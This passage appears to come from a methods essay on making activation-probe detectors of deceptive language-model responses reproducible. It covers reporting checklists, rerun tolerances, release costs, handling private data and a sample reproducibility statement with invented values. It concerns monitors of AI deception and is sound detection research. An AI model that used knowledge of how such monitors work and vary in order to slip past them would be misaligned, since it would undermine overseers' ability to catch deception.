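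A reproducible score can still be wrong. Khatri's retrained probes matched their earlier scores exactly, but they would have matched just as well if the scoring code had a bug. In a note dated November 2026, Mitra (2026) states that errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results of *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* unsupported.

### Deriving the reporting list

The three senses of reproducibility require different information. To repeat its own result, a team needs a complete record of the run, which can stay in a log file. To reproduce the result, another team needs the same materials and a list of every choice made in using them. To replicate it with new data, that team needs fewer details about the machine but a precise account of what the detector takes as input, how its makers chose it and how much its score varies. If the team doesn't know how much the score varies,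 it can't distinguish a failed replication from chance variation.

In the tables below, an item is essential if a different value could plausibly change the detector, many of its verdicts or the paper's conclusion. Items marked "bitwise only" normally affect just the last digits of the numerical results.

| Data and extraction | Reason to report it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset revision and source of each example | One name can cover different sets of responses | Essential |
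| Hash of the rows in order | A seed picks positions, so reordered rows give another split | Essential if a seed makes the split, otherwise a useful check |
| Split and group of each example | Others can use the same split and check for leakage | Essential |
| Language model revision | The weights behind a model's name can change | Essential |
| Chat template and system prompt | They add tokens that the model reads | Essential |
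| Stored token IDs | Converting text back to tokens can change the input | Essential |
| Layer, token positions and pooling rule | They define what the probe reads | Essential |
| Format of the weights | Quantisation changes the model itself | Essential |
| Format of the arithmetic | FP16 can overflow, and BF16 rounds coarsely | Essential |
| Batch size and padding | They change the order of addition | Bitwise only, for stored text |
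| GPU type and number, attention implementation | They also change the order of addition | Bitwise only, for stored text |
| Library versions | Kernels and default settings change between releases | Mostly bitwise only |

In Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes training data, template tokens made up 53% of a row's tokens and were identical in both classes. Bajwa and Poesio removed them because they diluted the average. A team that copied the rest of the method but averaged over every token would train its probe on very different vectors.

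Batch size becomes essential if the second team has to generate the responses again, since rounding can then change the text. For stored text, a team that can't match the batch size exactly can use any convenient one, because getting close has no advantage. Khatri found that 16-bit activations from batch sizes 4 and 16 were about as far apart as those from 4 and 8, as if each batch size added its own independent rounding noise.

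Detectors that compare an activation with its nearest neighbours may be an exception. In Khatri's BF16 runs, the ten nearest neighbours of a prompt activation had an average overlap of 0.95 between batch sizes, compared with 0.99 in FP16. For such detectors, batch size should be considered essential to report until its effect on verdicts has been measured.

| Training, selection and results | Reason to report it | Status |
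|---|---|---|
| Loss and penalty, written out | A value of 10 can mean strong or weak regularisation | Essential |
| Standardisation and the data it uses | It changes the effect of the penalty and can leak test data | Essential |
| Solver, tolerance and iteration limit | Stopping early can make the probe depend on its starting weights | Essential unless the solver converged |
| Every seed and where the code sets it | One number doesn't identify which draws it controls | Essential for splits, MLP probes and attention probes |
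| Full grid and number of configurations tried | A larger search raises the winning score by luck | Essential |
| Selection metric, data and rule for ties | Close scores can lead to very different layers | Essential |
| Threshold rule and data | The rule can change the detection rate greatly at the same AUROC | Essential |
| Number of times anyone scored the test set | Repeated use turns it into validation data | Essential |
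| Score and label of every test example | Others can compute new metrics and compare verdicts | Essential |
| Intervals and what they include | An interval over seeds omits the limited test set | Essential |
| Spread over seeds and splits | Others can judge whether their score is unusual | Essential |
| Flip rate between two stated configurations | Accuracy hides changes in individual verdicts | Essential for a detector meant for use |

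The reported number of configurations tried should include abandoned ones. An exact count is often impossible to reconstruct later, but an estimate such as "about 600, including two probe types we dropped" is still much more informative than no count.

A team can count its uses of the test set in a short log that records, for each use, the date, the detector scored and anything the team changed afterwards. The log matters more than the total because repeated evaluations are harmless unless a result leads the team to change the detector, for example by choosing a different pooling rule.

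*Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of errors by small language-model agents, handles seeds as recommended earlier, deriving a separately named random stream for each part of the study from one base seed. It also saves the item IDs and the raw record behind every score, so readers can check the selection without running the generator.

### How close a rerun has to be

A paper should state how far a reproduced result may differ from the reported one, because the right tolerance depends on what the team reproducing it keeps fixed. Someone who recalculates an AUROC from published scores should get exactly the same value. The invented detector is tested on 100 deceptive and 100 honest responses, so each deceptive-honest pair whose scores change order moves the AUROC by 0.0001.

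If the second team extracts the activations again from stored tokens, only rounding should change the results. Khatri found that rounding changed AUROC by at most 0.0005. A tolerance of 0.005 is ten times that, so a larger difference probably means the second team used a different template, layer or model revision.

New test data also brings sampling error. If the original team and the second team each have a standard error of 0.014, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

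√(0.014² + 0.014²) ≈ 0.020

so their AUROCs could differ by about 0.039 in either direction before the difference became significant at the 5% level. A score of 0.93 on new responses is therefore compatible with a published 0.96. On the original responses, it would indicate a mistake or a changed setting.

Bootstrap intervals are too wide for judging whether a rerun on other hardware has reproduced an AUROC, because they describe what would happen with different test examples, and a rerun uses the same ones. Bajwa and Poesio expect their AUROCs to stay within these intervals on other hardware. Their role-playing AUROC of 0.706 has an interval from 0.67 to 0.74. A rerun that gave 0.68 would be inside it, yet about 3,600 of the 137,641 pairs of honest and deceptive answers would have changed order, which rounding is very unlikely to cause.

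The informal follow-up used a similar tolerance. Before its main comparison, the new code had to reproduce an earlier AUROC of 0.2207 to within 0.020. It gave 0.2204 and passed, but code with a fairly serious bug could also have passed with a tolerance that wide.

### What the list costs

Most of the essential items take little storage. The table gives approximate sizes for the invented detector, assuming 50 tokens per response and four bytes per number.

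| Released file | Size | What another team can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, labels and IDs | Under 0.1 MB | Recalculate every metric, interval and verdict |
| Response token IDs | 0.2 MB, plus the prompts | Extract the activations again |
| Validation scores of all 480 configurations | 0.4 MB | Repeat the choice and estimate selection optimism |
| Pooled activations for every layer and pooling rule | 1.6 GB | Train the probes and repeat the whole search |
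| Activations for every token and layer | 26 GB | Try new pooling rules without running the model |

The first three files together are smaller than a typical photograph. For most papers, the pooled activations are also worth releasing, because a team without a large GPU can then repeat every step after extraction. Releasing the activations for every token is harder to justify if anyone can recreate them from the token IDs in a few minutes.

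Measuring the variation requires some extra computation. Repeating the full search on ten different splits means training 4,800 probes, which takes 80 minutes at one second each. Measuring the flip rate on stored text requires one more extraction run.

Keeping records is the larger burden, and the work increases sharply if the team postpones it. Khatri didn't log token IDs during extraction and had to reconstruct the generated tokens afterwards, which was possible because decoding was greedy and the saved files contained the output scores. The files covered only four positions, however, so Khatri could find the first saved position where two texts differed but not the exact token where they diverged. If the model had sampled its tokens at random, the output scores alone would not have been enough. The informal follow-up also lacked some records of the original run, which prevented a full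 check of the bug's effect.

A program can do most of this reporting by writing the model revision, package versions, command, seeds and data hashes into the same file as the result. Authors then only have to write by hand what the program can't record, such as why they chose a threshold or what they tried before the final grid.

### When the activations or texts must stay private

Outsiders can't extract activations from a closed model, so they can't fully reproduce a detector such as the one Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini, and publishing the probe's weights would not help much. The company can still release the scores, labels and thresholds so that others can check the metrics and intervals. It can also run the same code on an open model and publish everything from that run. Kramár and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 9B with public datasets partly do this, since other researchers can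 repeat the method on that model, but success on Gemma is only indirect evidence for the Gemini scores.

An outside auditor could rerun the extraction inside the company and publish the flip rate and the difference in AUROC. This would test reproducibility without requiring the company to release the activations, provided the auditor chose some of the test examples.

Texts can be too harmful or private to publish even when the model is open. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes as risk detectors, therefore releases different materials for different checks. The public files contain scores, labels, folds, thresholds and decisions, so readers can reconstruct the AUROCs, error counts and bootstrap intervals of the main analyses. Separate archives hold activations without the texts, so others can retrain some of the probes. The sensitive requests, their translations and the automated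 judges' responses stay private.

The paper also states that nobody else can repeat the extraction or the judging without the restricted texts, and that fully refitting the reference methods requires activations that the researchers withhold. Every paper with private data should state such limits, because "code available" otherwise suggests that readers can repeat the whole study.

Removing the text from an activation file doesn't make the file anonymous. *The Entanglement Wall* warns that someone might partly reconstruct the text or link an activation to a known request. For sensitive data, one score per example is safer to release than a vector of thousands of numbers.

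### Two appendices worth copying

Bajwa and Poesio's reproducibility appendix is short enough for almost any paper to imitate. They claim that rerunning three notebooks on the same hardware reproduces every reported number except the scores from an AI judge. Several measures support the claim:

- Each random step has its own generator, seeded where the code uses it, so running notebook cells in another order doesn't change the splits.
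- The group IDs for cross-validation are positions in a sorted list, which are the same in every Python process.
- The repository includes two of the source datasets with SHA-256 hashes, and the code requests a fixed revision of the third.
- A requirements file fixes the package versions, including PyTorch 2.11.0 and scikit-learn 1.9.0.

They also note that the AI judge's scores, the final digits on another GPU, and the wording of some generated text can change. This is unusually helpful because a second team knows in advance which differences to ignore. A separate table lists the penalty, the solver, the iteration limit and the attention probe's three seeds.

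The main omission is in the extraction set-up. The paper gives the model, the GPU and the 8-bit format of the weights, but not the batch size, the padding or the format of the arithmetic that doesn't run in 8 bits. By the rule used for the tables above, only the arithmetic format is essential. The released code may supply all three, but readers shouldn't have to search it for them.

Bajwa and Poesio expect another GPU to select the same layers, but this is also uncertain for deception. Layer 12 won only through the tie rule, so layer 13 would win if rounding reversed the order of a single pair of scores at layer 12. The scores may be too far apart for this to happen, but a perfect AUROC doesn't show how far apart they are. Publishing the scores at both layers would settle the question.

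In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) examined detectors that score a response by its similarity to the average safe response. Kadadekar used two sentence encoders and two Qwen language models, averaging the Qwen models' final-layer activations over the text. On data with human safety labels, the detectors' AUROC was between 0.457 and 0.545. Using the difference between the safe and unsafe averages raised it to between 0.588 and 0.738.

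Kadadekar's data splits don't depend on row order. The code standardises each prompt's letter case, spacing and character encoding, adds a fixed string called a salt, and computes a hash. The hash determines whether the prompt goes into the training, validation or test set, which hold about 70%, 15% and 15% of the prompts. All responses to a prompt land in the same set, and adding or deleting one prompt doesn't move any other. A new salt gives a new split, and Kadadekar used two alternative salts to confirm that the ranking of the main methods held for one encoder. The method can't ensure that paraphrases of a prompt land in the same set, because even a small change of wording produces a different hash.

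Each result file records the model and dataset revisions, hashes of the source files and of the rows in order, the package versions, the command, the salt and the bootstrap seed. Thirty-three automated tests cover steps such as grouping, removing duplicates and setting thresholds. The scripts that build the tables stop with an error if a recalculated main AUROC differs from its stored value, so a later code change can't alter the results unnoticed.

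This safeguard can't detect an error that was already present when Kadadekar stored the value, so the separate tests are needed. The paper also doesn't state a tolerance for rounding, and if the comparison has none, the build could fail on another GPU even though nothing is wrong.

Kadadekar admits that the records of exploratory computation are incomplete, which also makes it harder to judge how many variants preceded the final analysis. The reproducibility appendix doesn't list the number format or batch size for the Qwen activations, although the recorded commands may contain them. Neither appendix includes a flip rate or a log of how often the researchers scored the test set.

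### What conference checklists leave out

Conference checklists cover part of what a paper must report. The 2025 checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks for the data splits, the hyperparameters and how the authors chose them. It also asks for error bars, the sources of variation they include, the hardware and the running time. Its guidance asks whether the whole project used more computation than the reported experiments, which is a rough indication of how much else the authors tried. The responsible-research checklist of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) asks about the hyperparameter search, the settings of software packages, and whether a result is a maximum, a mean or a single run.

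These questions are written for machine learning in general, so a probing paper can answer all of them properly and still omit details that determine the result. Neither checklist has a specific question about the token positions, the pooling rule, the chat template, or the number format and batch size used for extraction. Neither requires a score for every test example, a flip rate or a record of test-set use. Conferences could fix much of this by adding one question for papers that use activations, on whether a reader could recreate the exact vector that the classifier received for each example.

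### A sample statement

Many papers describe the whole procedure in a line such as "seed 42, BF16, grid search on validation". For the invented detector, that line would have these gaps:

| One-line version | What is missing |
|---|---|
| "seed 42" | Which random draws it controls, where the code sets it, and how results vary with other seeds |
| "BF16" | Whether it applies to the weights, the arithmetic or the saved activations; the template, tokens and batch size |
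| "grid search on validation" | The grid, the number of attempts, the metric, the rule for ties and the threshold |
| No mention | The data and model revisions, the grouping of responses, the solver, standardisation, test-set use, intervals and flip rate |

A complete statement takes about a page. All the values below are invented, like the detector itself, and the hashes are shortened.

> **Data.** We use revision 4c1d9e of the dataset, which has one honest and one deceptive response to each of 500 questions. The SHA-256 hash of the ordered rows begins 7b03f2. We assigned 300 questions to training, 100 to validation and 100 to testing, using a local generator with seed 42. splits.csv lists the source, question and split of every response. **Extraction.** We ran revision 91ae07 of the language model on stored token IDs, using its default chat template with a fixed date. We converted the BF16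 weights to FP32 and ran all arithmetic in FP32 with TF32 turned off. We processed one response at a time on one A100 GPU, without padding or a key-value cache. We saved FP32 activations after all 32 layers, for response tokens only, and found no NaN or infinite values. requirements.txt lists the package versions, and the command file names the attention implementation. **Training.** We standardised each activation value with its training-set mean and standard deviation. We trained logistic regression by minimising the summed cross-entropy plus (λ/2)‖w‖², with an unpenalised constant. We used the L-BFGS solver in scikit-learn with C = 1/λ, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and at most 5,000 iterations. Every run converged, and training involved no random draws. **Selection.** We tried 480 configurations, combining 32 layers, three pooling rules (last token, average and maximum) and five values of λ (0.1,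 1, 10, 100 and 1,000). We also tried one MLP probe and dropped it after seeing its validation score. We chose the configuration with the highest validation AUROC, with ties going to the layer nearest the middle. It uses layer 17, average pooling and λ = 10, and has a validation AUROC of 0.97. We set the threshold at the second-highest score among the 100 honest validation responses, and flag any response that scores above it. We fixed all these choices before scoring the test set, which we did once for the main results. **Results.** The test AUROC is 0.96, with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 0.98. We calculated the interval by resampling test questions with seed 43 while keeping the probe fixed, so it omits variation from training. The detector flags 66 of 100 deceptive responses (95% interval 56–75%) and 2 of 100 honest ones (0.2–7%). After fixing the detector, we repeated the whole procedure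 on ten new splits, with seeds 100 to 109. The test AUROC ranged from 0.93 to 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.016. **Numerical checks.** We extracted the test activations again in BF16 with a batch size of 32, keeping the probe and threshold unchanged. None of the 200 classifications changed, so the true flip rate is probably below 1.5%. The largest change in a score was 0.02, and the closest score was 0.05 from the threshold. When we also generated the responses again in this configuration, 6 classifications changed (3%). On stored tokens, we would regard an AUROC within 0.005 of ours as a successful reproduction. **Release.** We provide the token IDs, pooled activations, probe weights, validation scores of all 480 configurations and the dropped MLP probe, and the score and label of every test response. We do not provide activations for individual tokens, which the extraction script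 can recreate.
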